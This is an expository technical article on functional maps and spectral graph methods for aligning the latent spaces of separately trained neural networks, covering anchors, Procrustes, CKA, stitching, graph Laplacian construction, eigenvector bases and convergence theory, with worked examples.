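# Functional maps and spectral methods for aligning the latent spaces of trained models

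## What a functional map between two models is

A functional map is a matrix that converts functions on one collection of data points into matching functions on another, where a function is any rule that gives each point a number. In machine learning, the two collections are usually the internal representations that two separately trained models produce for the same inputs. For example, given each photograph's distance from one chosen photograph in the first model's representation, the map returns the matching distances in the second's. The matrix is small, often about fifty by fifty. The technique comes from computer graphics, where it was first used to match 3D shapes, and it reached the study of neural networks in 2024.

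### Two encoders, two sets of coordinates

An encoder is a model, or the front part of one, that turns an input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The space of these vectors is the encoder's latent space. Two encoders can do equally well at a task and still put the same input in unrelated places. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) imagines a convolutional network and a transformer trained to similar accuracy on the same image classification task. The first maps "fluffy Persian cat" to a 512-dimensional vector that begins 0.82, −0.34, 0.91. The second maps it to a 2,048-dimensional vector that begins −0.47, 0.65, −0.23.

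Even models with the same architecture can have different latent spaces. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained one small autoencoder several times on images of handwritten digits. An autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Here the narrow layer held only two numbers, so the team could plot each latent space directly. The coordinates differed from run to run, but the distances between digits stayed roughly the same. The team also compared two published sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between a word's two vectors was 0.01, about what unrelated vectors would give.

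Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, want to relate models' latent spaces partly to compare what the models learned. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) describe two extremes, a "snowflakes" scenario in which every training run produces different internals and an "Anna Karenina" scenario in which all successful models end up with roughly the same ones. In the second scenario, a finding about one model has a fair chance of holding for another.

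Researchers also want to reuse one model's interpretability tools on another. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps (a matrix plus a constant shift) between smaller and larger language models of the same family, and used them to transfer such tools. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept off a model's activations, kept nearly all their accuracy. Steering vectors, which are directions that push a model's output towards some property, worked well for some target languages and poorly for others. A transferred sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a large dictionary of features, did worse than one trained on the larger model from scratch. But in one pair of models, training that started from the transferred autoencoder took 30 to 50% less computation.

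### Methods that work on the vectors

Most methods for relating two latent spaces start from anchors. An anchor is a pair of representations of the same item, one from each model, such as both models' encodings of one photograph, or one model's encoding of a photograph and the other's encoding of its caption. Model A's anchor vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$, and model B's form the rows of $Y$, in the same order.

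Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that best carries $X$ onto $Y$:

$$R^* = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|XR - Y\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A singular value decomposition solves the problem in one step: if $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $R^* = UV^\top$. The two matrices need the same width, so Sarkar (2026), in *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, cut the longer vectors down to the length of the shorter ones.

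Relative representations leave both spaces where they are and describe each point afresh by its similarities to a fixed list of anchors. If $e_x$ is the vector for item $x$, its relative representation is

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}), \dots, \cos(e_x, e_{a_m})\big).$$

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a space does not change these cosines, so two spaces that differ only in those ways have identical relative representations. With 300 anchors, Moschella and colleagues raised the agreement between FastText and Word2Vec from 0.01 to 0.86.

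Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each space along which the paired vectors correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs of directions in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of these correlations is a similarity score that doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation of either space. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that, because of this invariance, every representation gets the same score once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are examples and the examples' vectors are linearly independent.

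Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), tabulates the similarity between every pair of examples within each model and then compares the two tables. In its linear form, with the columns of $X$ and $Y$ centred on zero,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1. Rotation and uniform rescaling do not change it, but other linear transformations can. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the usual estimate can be too high on small samples.

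Stitching is a test by use: feed one model's representations into a later part of another model, or into a classifier trained on the other model, and see how well the result performs. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015. Bansal and colleagues join the front part $r$ of one model to everything after layer $\ell$ of model A through a simple trainable layer $s$, and define the stitching penalty as

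$$\min_s \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r) - \mathcal{L}(A),$$

the extra loss that the swap causes. They point out that adding a thousand random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, though a stitching layer can simply discard them. Stitching has its own weakness. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, reached high accuracy with small image networks even when they fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier position in the other. They suspect that the trained stitch finds some different representation that happens to yield similar results.

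### From points to functions

A table of relative representations has one row per item and one column per anchor. Moschella and colleagues use the rows, each of which describes an item. Functional maps are built from columns like the ones in this table. Each column is a function on the data, because it assigns every item a number, the item's similarity to a single anchor. Both models have a version of this function, and the two versions may well agree even where the models' vectors have nothing in common.

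Ovsjanikov, Ben-Chen and colleagues, in *Functional Maps*, worked out the idea for surfaces, and the same steps hold for any two sets of points. Let $T$ be a one-to-one correspondence that sends each point of A to its counterpart in B, and let $f$ be a function on A's points. Then $T$ carries $f$ to a function $g$ on B's points:

$$g = f\circ T^{-1}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad g(y) = f(T^{-1}(y)).$$

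The value of $g$ at a point $y$ is the value of $f$ at the point of A that matches $y$. For example, if $f$ is 1 on A's representations of cat pictures and 0 elsewhere, then $g$ is 1 on B's representations of the same pictures and 0 elsewhere.

Write $T_F$ for this operation on functions. It is linear, however crooked $T$ itself may be:

$$T_F(\alpha f_1 + \beta f_2) = (\alpha f_1 + \beta f_2)\circ T^{-1} = \alpha\,T_F(f_1) + \beta\,T_F(f_2).$$

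Carrying a function across only moves its values to new points, so adding two functions before the move gives the same result as adding them after. $T_F$ also preserves all the information in $T$. It sends the function that is 1 at a single point $a$ and 0 everywhere else to the function that is 1 at $T(a)$ and 0 everywhere else, so we can recover $T$ from $T_F$.

A linear operation becomes a matrix as soon as one picks bases. Choose basis functions $\phi^A_1, \phi^A_2, \dots$ on A's points and $\phi^B_1, \phi^B_2, \dots$ on B's, and write $f = \sum_i a_i\phi^A_i$. By linearity it is enough to know where each basis function goes. If $T_F(\phi^A_i) = \sum_j c_{ji}\,\phi^B_j$, then the coefficients of $g$ are $b_j = \sum_i c_{ji}a_i$, or in short

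$$b = Ca.$$

This matrix $C$ is the functional map. When B's basis functions have unit length and are perpendicular to one another, each entry is an inner product, $c_{ji} = \langle T_F(\phi^A_i), \phi^B_j\rangle$.

Suppose both models encode the same $n$ inputs and the researcher knows the whole matching. If the items are numbered in the same order for both models and the columns of $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ are the basis functions, then $C = \Phi_B^\top\Phi_A$. Each entry $C_{ij}$ measures how much B's $i$-th basis function overlaps with A's $j$-th.

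Usually the researcher knows only a few anchors, or none, and must estimate $C$. Working with functions makes this easier. The number of possible point-to-point matchings grows very quickly with the number of points, but each pair of functions that should correspond, with coefficients $a$ and $b$, gives a set of linear equations $Ca = b$. Maps are also easy to combine, since going from A to B and then to a third model is a matrix product. However, many matrices don't come from any correspondence. The zero matrix, for example, sends every function to the constant 0, while a real correspondence preserves the set of values that a function takes. Estimating $C$ therefore requires a further constraint, which the geometry of the two datasets can supply.

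### The Laplacian and its smoothest patterns

If each basis function is a spike at one item, $C$ is an $n\times n$ matrix of zeros and ones, so this basis doesn't make the map any more compact. Ovsjanikov and colleagues ask for a basis in which a few functions approximate most natural functions well, and whose span changes little when the surface deforms slightly. The eigenfunctions of the Laplacian have both properties.

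For trained models the Laplacian comes from a neighbour graph, which joins each data point to its nearest neighbours in the latent space by edges with weights $w_{ij}$, larger for closer pairs. In its plainest form the graph Laplacian $L$ acts on a function $f$ by

$$(Lf)_i = \sum_j w_{ij}(f_i - f_j),$$

which is how far $f$ at point $i$ stands above its values at the neighbours. Think of $f$ as temperature. Heat leaves a point that is hotter than its neighbours, so the temperatures obey $df/dt = -Lf$. Most patterns of hot and cold change shape as they even out. An eigenvector, a pattern with $L\phi = \lambda\phi$, keeps its shape and only fades, in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$. A small eigenvalue $\lambda$ belongs to a broad, gentle pattern, warm at one end of the data and cool at the other, which takes a long time to fade. A large one belongs to a pattern that alternates between neighbours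 and vanishes almost at once. The same patterns are the pure tones of a drum with that shape, and $\lambda$ is then the square of the frequency.

For a chain of three points with edges of weight 1, the eigenvectors, before scaling to unit length, are $(1,1,1)$, $(1,0,-1)$ and $(1,-2,1)$, with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. The constant pattern never fades, the tilt from end to end fades slowly, and the zigzag fades fastest.

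The spectral basis consists of the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Ovsjanikov and colleagues tested how many were needed on models of a cat in different poses, each with 27,800 points. Thirty to forty eigenfunctions captured the true matching almost perfectly. A $40\times 40$ matrix has 1,600 entries, about a seventeenth as many as a list of every point's match. A slight deformation can flip the signs of individual eigenfunctions or swap their order, but the space that the first $k$ span is stable as long as there is a clear gap between the $k$th eigenvalue and the next.

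### What an isometry does to the map

An isometry is a correspondence that preserves distances measured along the data surface. Rolling up a sheet of paper is an isometry and stretching a sheet of rubber is not. The central theorem of the 2012 paper has two parts. If $T$ preserves volume, which every isometry does, then $C$ is orthogonal: $C^\top C = I$. If $T$ is an isometry, then its functional map also commutes with the Laplacian,

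$$L_B\,T_F = T_F\,L_A.$$

Two operations commute when their order does not matter. Here, letting heat spread on A and then carrying the pattern to B gives the same result as carrying the pattern to B first and letting it spread there. This is because the Laplacian depends only on distances between nearby points, which the isometry preserves. On a graph, the condition is that edges between matching pairs of points have equal weights.

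The rest follows in a few lines. Take an eigenvector of A, with $L_A\phi = \lambda\phi$. Then

$$L_B(T_F\phi) = T_F(L_A\phi) = \lambda\,T_F\phi,$$

so the carried pattern is an eigenvector of B with the same eigenvalue. The inverse map gives the same result in the other direction, and the two lists of eigenvalues agree. Put the eigenvalues on the diagonals of matrices $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$, and the commuting rule becomes $C\Lambda_A = \Lambda_B C$, or entry by entry

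$$c_{ji}\,(\lambda^A_i - \lambda^B_j) = 0.$$

An entry of $C$ can be nonzero only where the two corresponding eigenvalues are equal. If no eigenvalue repeats, $C$ is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is $+1$ or $-1$ because $C$ preserves lengths. The sign is arbitrary because $\phi$ and $-\phi$ are equally valid eigenvectors. If an eigenvalue repeats, its eigenvectors can mix with one another, and $C$ has a small orthogonal block for that eigenvalue.

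Ovsjanikov and colleagues show that $C$ is orthogonal when $T$ preserves volume, using the matrix $D$ of the reverse map, from B to A. Under this condition, the integral defining $D_{ij}$ equals the one defining $C_{ji}$, so $D = C^\top$. $D$ is also the inverse of $C$, so $C^\top C = I$.

The three-point chain illustrates the theorem and shows how it can mislead. Reversing the chain is an isometry whose map is diagonal with entries $1, -1, 1$. Leaving every point in place is also an isometry, with entries $1, 1, 1$. Geometry alone cannot determine which of the two is correct, and the same problem arises in shape matching with an animal's left and right sides. Swapping only the first two points breaks the chain, but the full $3\times 3$ matrix is still orthogonal. Any one-to-one matching of a finite set of points gives an orthogonal $C$ at full size under the ordinary inner product, however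 badly it scrambles the neighbours. The scrambling shows up only after truncation. With two patterns kept, the second diagonal entry of the swap's map is 0.5, where an isometry would have 1 or −1, because most of the tilt has moved into the discarded zigzag. Orthogonality is therefore informative for a truncated map, because it requires A's smooth patterns to land among B's smooth patterns.

The course notes *Computing and Processing Correspondences with Functional Maps*, by Ovsjanikov, Corman and colleagues (2017), also state the converse of the theorem. In the full basis, an orthogonal $C$ implies that $T$ preserves volume locally, and a $C$ that commutes with the Laplacians implies that $T$ is an isometry. Real correspondences are at best close to isometries, which gives $C$ only limited structure. In the cat experiments, over 94% of the entries of $C$ were below 0.1, so the matrices were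 nearly sparse, but even mild stretching spread the diagonal into a funnel that widened towards the high frequencies.

### From 3D shapes to trained models

*Functional maps* (*ACM Transactions on Graphics*, July 2012) addressed how to match points between two bodies in different poses. Earlier spectral methods paired eigenfunctions one to one, which assumes a diagonal $C$, and even near-isometries violate that assumption. A full matrix lets an eigenfunction on one body map to a combination of eigenfunctions on the other. The new method needed little more than a single linear solve, and it beat the leading methods of the time on two standard collections of shapes.

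According to *Latent Functional Maps* (Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024), Wang and colleagues and Hermanns and colleagues then used the framework to match graphs, and Pegoraro and colleagues used it for learning on graphs. The map kept its useful properties when the eigenvectors came from a graph instead of a surface. More recently, *Graph Alignment via Dual-Pass Spectral Encoding and Latent Space Communication* (2025) estimates a map between the eigenvectors of two graph Laplacians and penalises any failure of the map to commute with the Laplacians. The extension to graphs also made the framework usable for neural networks, whose latent spaces have only scattered points and no surface mesh. Fumero and colleagues replaced the missing surface with a neighbour graph and called the result a latent functional map (LFM).

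The theorem still holds for latent spaces, but its premise of near-isometry is much less certain there. A walking person's skin barely stretches, so it is safe to assume that two scans of one body are nearly isometric. Nothing guarantees the same for two training runs, and Kornblith and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. Multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix $M$ and the next layer's weights by $M^{-1}$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Two models can therefore behave identically while one latent space is a stretched and sheared copy of the other.

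If trained models are nearly isometric, it is because training tends to make them so, and there is some evidence that it does. Kornblith and colleagues note that gradient descent is itself sensitive to stretching. They also found that networks trained from different random starts had similar large principal components, the directions of greatest variation, which mostly determine the distances between examples. The repeated autoencoders of Moschella and colleagues provide further evidence. Each case involves a single architecture and dataset, which are about the most favourable conditions possible. Sarkar compared an image encoder and a text encoder with no shared training, found similar eigenvalues but a map with almost nothing on its diagonal, and concluded that the isometry assumption fails for that pair.

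So isometry is a hypothesis about a particular pair of models and a particular distance, and anyone who uses the theorem has to test that hypothesis. Fumero and colleagues took one set of digit representations, rotated a copy and added increasing amounts of noise. Without noise, the two sets were isometric by construction and $C$ was diagonal, as the theorem requires. As the noise grew, $C$ lost its diagonal structure, and this happened sooner when they built the neighbour graphs from straight-line distances than when they used angles.

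## Building the neighbour graph and its spectral basis

A functional map can relate only the patterns that the two spectral bases contain, and those patterns depend on how the researcher builds the neighbour graphs. For each model, the researcher encodes a sample of items, measures the distances between their vectors, joins each point to its nearest neighbours, weights the edges, forms the Laplacian and keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Every step involves a choice, and Fumero and colleagues made several of these choices very differently from Sarkar.

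### The sample and the distance

Fumero and colleagues built each graph from 3,000 points when comparing image encoders and from 2,000 words when comparing word vectors. Sarkar used 1,000 photographs and averaged the vectors of each photograph's five captions, so that both graphs had one node per photograph. The two graphs need not contain the same items, but the items should come from the same source in the same proportions, because a spectral basis reflects where the points are concentrated as well as the shape they form.

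The usual distances are the straight-line (Euclidean) distance $\|x-y\|$ and the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors. For vectors scaled to unit length, $\|x-y\|^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$, so both distances give every point the same neighbours. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a vector's length should affect which points count as its neighbours.

The limited evidence so far favours angles. In the noise test by Fumero and colleagues, angles kept the map diagonal for longer, and retrieval scores tended to fall as the diagonal broke up. Scaling vectors to unit length also suppresses hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that scaling reduced the skewness of neighbour counts from 11.62 to 0.37 in its highest-dimensional synthetic Gaussian data. However, angles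 discard anything a model encodes in a vector's length.

### Neighbours and edge weights

Let $q$ be the number of neighbours per point. (Most papers write $k$ for both this and the number of eigenvectors.) The nearest-neighbour relation is not symmetric, because a remote point's nearest neighbours usually have closer neighbours of their own. The Laplacian needs symmetric weights, so one joins two points if either is among the other's $q$ nearest. Fumero and colleagues and Sarkar both follow this rule. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) recommends trying it first, because it gives a sparse matrix and tolerates poorly chosen parameters.

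A stricter rule joins two points only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, which tends to keep regions of different density separate. Joining all pairs within a fixed radius is riskier. In von Luxburg's example, the points in a dense crescent were tightly connected at a radius that left a sparser cluster barely connected.

The edges then need weights that shrink with distance. Sarkar uses the Gaussian

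$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the average distance from a point to its 15th neighbour. A pair at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of 0.37 and a pair at $2\sigma$ gets 0.018, so an outlier can have its full count of neighbours and hardly any connection to them. Self-tuned weights replace $\sigma^2$ with the product $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ of the two points' own neighbour distances. Cheng and Wu (2020), in *Convergence of Graph Laplacian with kNN Self-tuned Kernels*, showed that weights of this kind give less random error in sparse regions than a fixed bandwidth.

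| | Fumero and colleagues | Sarkar |
|---|---|---|
| Points in each graph | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Neighbours per point | 300 (10% of the sample) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Distance | mainly angular | Euclidean |
| Laplacian | symmetric normalised | symmetric normalised |
| Eigenvectors | first 50 | 50, after dropping the first |

A graph that connects each point to a tenth of the sample is hardly local. CIFAR-100, one of the datasets Fumero and colleagues used, has 100 image classes. A balanced sample of 3,000 contains 30 images per class, so at least 271 of an image's 300 neighbours belong to other classes. Weights that fall steeply with distance can restore some locality, but a graph this dense will mostly capture broad structure.

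Sarkar uses 15 neighbours, which keeps the graph local but risks fitting noise. For large samples of $n$ points, a nearest-neighbour graph becomes connected once the number of neighbours $q$ is of the order of $\log n$, which is about 7 for 1,000 points.

The two studies also differ in their encoders and data, so we can't tell from their results which graph is better. Sarkar tried only one graph setting and warns that the similarity between the two models' eigenvalues may come partly from building both graphs in the same way. Von Luxburg found spectral clustering quite sensitive to the choice of graph and admits that none of her rules of thumb has a firm theoretical basis. Rebuilding both graphs with half and with double the neighbours is therefore a useful way to check whether a conclusion still holds.

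### The normalised Laplacian

The degree of a point is the total weight of its edges, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$. With the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$ and the weights in a matrix $W$, the plain Laplacian is $L = D - W$. It measures the roughness of a function $f$ through

$$f^\top L f = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2.$$

There are two normalised versions:

$$L_{\mathrm{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{rw}} = I - D^{-1}W.$$

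The matrix $D^{-1}W$ in $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$ holds the step probabilities of a random walk that is more likely to follow heavier edges. $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$ have the same eigenvalues, all between 0 and 2. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$, then $D^{1/2}u$ is an eigenvector of $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$.

The three matrices behave alike if all points have similar degrees. Otherwise, the unnormalised Laplacian can fail badly. Once one of its eigenvalues comes close to the smallest degree in the graph, the corresponding eigenvector tends to be concentrated at a single point, so it gives no information about the rest of the data. Von Luxburg shows this happening with only 200 points. The normalised versions don't have this problem.

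$L_{\mathrm{sym}}$ is the more convenient of the two. Its eigenvectors are orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, so $C = \Phi_B^\top\Phi_A$ holds without modification. But the entries of its first eigenvector are proportional to $\sqrt{d_i}$. Sarkar calls this eigenvector constant and drops it, which is exactly right only when all the degrees are equal. Von Luxburg prefers $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$, whose first eigenvector is constant on a connected graph. Dividing entry $i$ of each $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$ eigenvector by $\sqrt{d_i}$ gives the eigenvectors of $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$, but every later inner product must then weight the points by their degrees.

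### A four-node path worked by hand

Take four points in a row, a–b–c–d, with edges of weight 1. The plain Laplacian is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&0&0\\ -1&2&-1&0\\ 0&-1&2&-1\\ 0&0&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Reversing the path leaves $L$ unchanged, so one can look for eigenvectors that either stay the same under reversal, $(s,t,t,s)$, or change sign, $(s,t,-t,-s)$.

For the sign-changing kind, the first two rows of $L\phi=\lambda\phi$ read

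$$s - t = \lambda s, \qquad -s + 3t = \lambda t.$$

These equations have a nonzero solution only if $(1-\lambda)(3-\lambda) = 1$, or $\lambda^2-4\lambda+2=0$, which gives $\lambda = 2\pm\sqrt2$, or about 0.586 and 3.414. With $\lambda = 0.586$, the first equation gives $t = 0.414s$, and scaling to unit length gives the eigenvector $(0.653, 0.271, -0.271, -0.653)$.

For the unchanged kind, the rows give $s-t=\lambda s$ and $-s+t=\lambda t$. These equations have two solutions: $s=t$ with $\lambda=0$, which is the constant pattern, and $t=-s$ with $\lambda=2$, which gives $(0.5,-0.5,-0.5,0.5)$.

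The eigenvalues are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The first non-constant pattern goes steadily from negative at one end of the path to positive at the other, and the second has one sign at the ends and the opposite sign in the middle. The last, $(0.271,-0.653,0.653,-0.271)$, changes sign at every step. Keeping only the two smooth non-constant patterns reduces a map between two such paths to a $2\times2$ matrix, which is small enough to solve for by hand.

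### How many eigenvectors to keep

The eigenvectors of real graphs have to be computed numerically. Nearest-neighbour graphs with small $q$ are sparse, and Lanczos methods can find their first few eigenvectors without computing the rest. Fumero and colleagues needed at most two minutes to compute the eigenvectors and the functional map for a graph of 3,000 nodes.

They also varied the number of eigenvectors $k$ while matching FastText word vectors to Word2Vec ones from five anchors. Their score was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct word ranked first, ½ for one ranked second and so on. The score rose sharply to over 0.6 at about 25 eigenvectors, and from there the estimated map did as well as one computed from the true matching. So with fewer eigenvectors, the basis was too coarse to tell words apart. There is no evidence that the threshold would be 25 for another pair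 of models. With Sarkar's image and text encoders, the share of photographs matched to the right caption rose from 0.7% with 10 eigenvectors to only 3.3% with 100, with no comparable jump.

A basis of $k$ eigenvectors can represent at most $k$ linearly independent functions, so 50 eigenvectors cannot reproduce the indicator functions of all 100 CIFAR-100 classes. A larger basis can represent more functions, but the map between two such bases has $k^2$ entries to estimate, and the added eigenvectors are rougher and less stable.

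A common rule is to stop adding eigenvectors just before a large gap in the eigenvalues. This works well for data in clearly separated clusters, but von Luxburg shows that the gap disappears as the clusters increasingly overlap. Fumero and colleagues regard choosing $k$ without extensive experiments as an open problem.

### What the convergence theorems promise

The appeal to geometry assumes that the graph stands in for a smooth surface, or manifold, on which the data lie. Several theorems justify this for large samples. Calder and García Trillos (2019), in *Improved spectral convergence rates for graph Laplacians on epsilon-graphs and k-NN graphs*, prove that the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a nearest-neighbour graph approach those of an operator on the manifold as $n$ grows, as long as $q$ is much larger than $\log n$ and much smaller than $n$. If $m$ is the dimension of the manifold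 and

$$q \ge C\,n^{4/(m+4)}(\log n)^{m/(m+4)},$$

the error is at most a constant times $(q/n)^{1/m}$. Too few neighbours leave the graph irregular at its finest scale, and too many blur the manifold.

Fumero and colleagues say they chose 300 neighbours from these estimates, using the number of coordinates in the latent space as an upper bound on $m$. The formula gives little guidance, though. For 3,000 points and 768 coordinates, with the unknown constant $C$ set to 1, it yields only about 8 neighbours. If the data had 10 dimensions, it would yield about 44. For such data, the error term for 300 neighbours is $0.1^{1/10}$, or 0.79, before multiplying by another unknown constant. With ten times as many points and the same 300 neighbours, it would still be 0.63.

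Better algorithms can't remove this difficulty. García Trillos, Li and Venkatraman (2025), in *Minimax Rates for the Estimation of Eigenpairs of Weighted Laplace-Beltrami Operators*, prove that in $m$ dimensions no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $n^{-2/(m+4)}$. Graph Laplacians nearly reach that rate, given slightly smoother data. At that rate, halving the error in 10 dimensions takes 128 times as many points.

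The theorems also assume independent samples from a smooth, connected manifold without boundary, with a smooth density that is positive everywhere. If a classifier's latent space separates the classes into distinct clusters, the manifold is no longer connected. The version for nearest-neighbour graphs covers the unnormalised Laplacian with Euclidean distances, though *Error estimates for spectral convergence of the graph Laplacian* (2018) proves convergence rates for a family of graph Laplacians that includes both normalised versions.

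Even when everything converges, the limit depends on the density $\rho$ of the points. For nearest-neighbour graphs it is

$$\Delta f = -\frac{1}{2\rho}\,\mathrm{div}\!\left(\rho^{\,1-2/m}\,\nabla f\right).$$

Two encoders whose embeddings lie on the same surface but concentrate in different parts of it will therefore have different spectral bases. Cheng and Wu's weights include a parameter that changes how the density of the embeddings affects the limit.

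These convergence results give some assurance that a new sample would produce nearly the same basis. They don't cover comparisons between two models, and the isometry theorem holds on finite graphs without them.

### How a basis goes wrong

A disconnected graph is the easiest fault to detect, because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces. The eigenvectors for those eigenvalues are constant on each piece. Three stray outliers joined only to each other would take up one of the 50 places in the basis. Almost-separate pieces, which may reflect real classes in the data, give eigenvalues just above zero. The usual remedy for a disconnected graph is to raise $q$. *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components, and Applications in Data Science* (2017) instead proposes joining each point to a random few from a longer list of neighbours, such as 2 of its nearest 7.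 This keeps the number of edges the same and makes each cluster much more likely to be connected.

Uneven density shows up as a wide spread of node degrees, or as eigenvectors that are nearly zero except on a few points in sparse regions. Self-tuned weights help with this problem.

Hubs are harder to avoid because they arise from high dimensionality. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the cause with 10,000 distances between random Gaussian points in 300 dimensions. None was below 20 and most were around 25. When distances are this similar, a little noise changes which points are nearest, and a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others. The hub's edges then link largely unrelated regions.

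Real embeddings have hubs too. *GICDM* (2026) counted how often each ImageNet picture appeared in other pictures' lists of five nearest neighbours, using the image encoder DINOv2. The top 1% appeared more than four times as often as average, and 10% never appeared. DINOv2 was the least affected of the encoders tested. A point that appears in no other point's list keeps its own $q$ edges under the "either" rule but has none under the mutual rule, so a mutual graph with five neighbours would isolate a tenth of these pictures. The package *scikit-hubness* (2019) measures hubs and offers several ways to reduce them.

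Even on a good graph, the signs of the eigenvectors are arbitrary. *Laplacian Canonization* (2023) notes that $k$ eigenvectors allow $2^k$ sign combinations, or about a quadrillion for $k = 50$. A functional map absorbs the sign flips, but comparing two models' spectral coordinates directly would give wrong results.

When several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, there is more freedom in choosing them. If they are the columns of $V$, then the columns of $VQ$ are equally valid for any orthogonal matrix $Q$, as *Expressive Sign Equivariant Networks for Spectral Geometric Learning* (2023) explains. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) reports repeated eigenvalues in several kinds of real graph data.

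Nearly equal eigenvalues are almost as bad, because a small disturbance can mix their eigenvectors or swap their order. The Davis–Kahan theorem puts a limit on the damage. If a disturbance $H$ changes the Laplacian, and a gap $\delta$ separates a group of eigenvalues from the others, then

$$\|\sin\Theta\| \le \frac{\|H\|}{\delta},$$

where $\Theta$ holds the angles between the old and new spaces that the group spans. In Sarkar's image graph the 50 eigenvalues run from 0.032 to 0.662, an average gap of about 0.013. For a typical single eigenvector, a disturbance of that size already makes the bound useless, since a sine never exceeds 1.

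Mixing among eigenvectors with near-equal eigenvalues spreads the entries of the functional map $C$ into blocks around the diagonal, even if the two models agree. This mixing does not explain large entries far from the diagonal.

### Coordinates for new points

The eigenvectors have values only at the points in the graph. To place a new item without recomputing everything, one can use the eigenvector equation itself. Rearranging $L_{\mathrm{rw}}u=\lambda u$ gives

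$$u_i = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{d_i}\,u_j,$$

so each value is the weighted average of the neighbours' values, scaled up by $1/(1-\lambda)$. The Nyström extension applies the same formula to a new point $x$, with weights $w(x,x_j)$ to the points in the graph:

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\frac{\sum_j w(x,x_j)\,u_j}{\sum_j w(x,x_j)}.$$

The scaling also amplifies errors. The factor is close to 1 for the smoothest patterns but about 3 at $\lambda=0.662$, and the formula breaks down as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

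SpectralNet trains a neural network to produce the coordinates instead. Yacobi, Talmon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data*, use it for images and text. The network $F$ takes a vector and returns $k$ numbers, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(F(X)^\top L\,F(X)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(X)^\top F(X)=I.$$

The first part favours smooth outputs, and the constraint stops them from all becoming the same function. A new point then needs only one pass through the network. However, rotating all $k$ outputs together leaves the loss unchanged, so training finds the right space but not necessarily the individual eigenvectors. A functional map that relies on matching eigenvalues needs the outputs to be rotated first so that $F^\top L F$ is diagonal.

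Fumero and colleagues describe a new point by its distances to every node in the graph, so they don't need to extend the eigenvectors to it. These distances form a function on the graph, and the functional map can transfer that function's $k$ spectral coefficients to the other model.

### Why smooth patterns should carry meaning

Keeping the smoothest patterns makes sense only if they capture what matters about the data. Yacobi and colleagues argue that they should, because a good encoder puts items with similar meanings close together. A random walk on the neighbour graph then mostly moves between related items, and the smoothest eigenvectors separate the groups that the walk takes longest to move between. Using captioned photographs, they found that walks on the image graph resembled the corresponding walks on the text graph more than they resembled shuffled ones.

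For class labels, the same point follows from the roughness formula. If a function is 1 on one class and 0 elsewhere, $f^\top L f$ is the total weight of the edges that leave the class. If few edges leave it, the label is a smooth function, and a small basis can represent it well.

The argument fails for properties that vary between close neighbours. An encoder might record whether a sentence contains "not" along a direction with too little variation to affect which sentences are nearest. A probe could read that property off the vectors, but it would be a rough function on the graph, so truncation would remove most of it. Sarkar suspects that what images and captions share does not lie mainly in the smooth patterns either.

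In one case, theory predicts smooth representations inside a language model. Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model long sequences of words produced by a random walk on a graph, such as a grid with a word at each node. The model's internal representations gradually arranged themselves in the shape of the graph. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) explain this in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* by proving that, as the context and then the number of layers grow, the rough part of the representations becomes negligible next to the smooth part. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two main directions of variation closely matched the second and third eigenvectors that the theory predicted. Those two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, so the team could freely rotate the predicted picture to line it up with the observed one.

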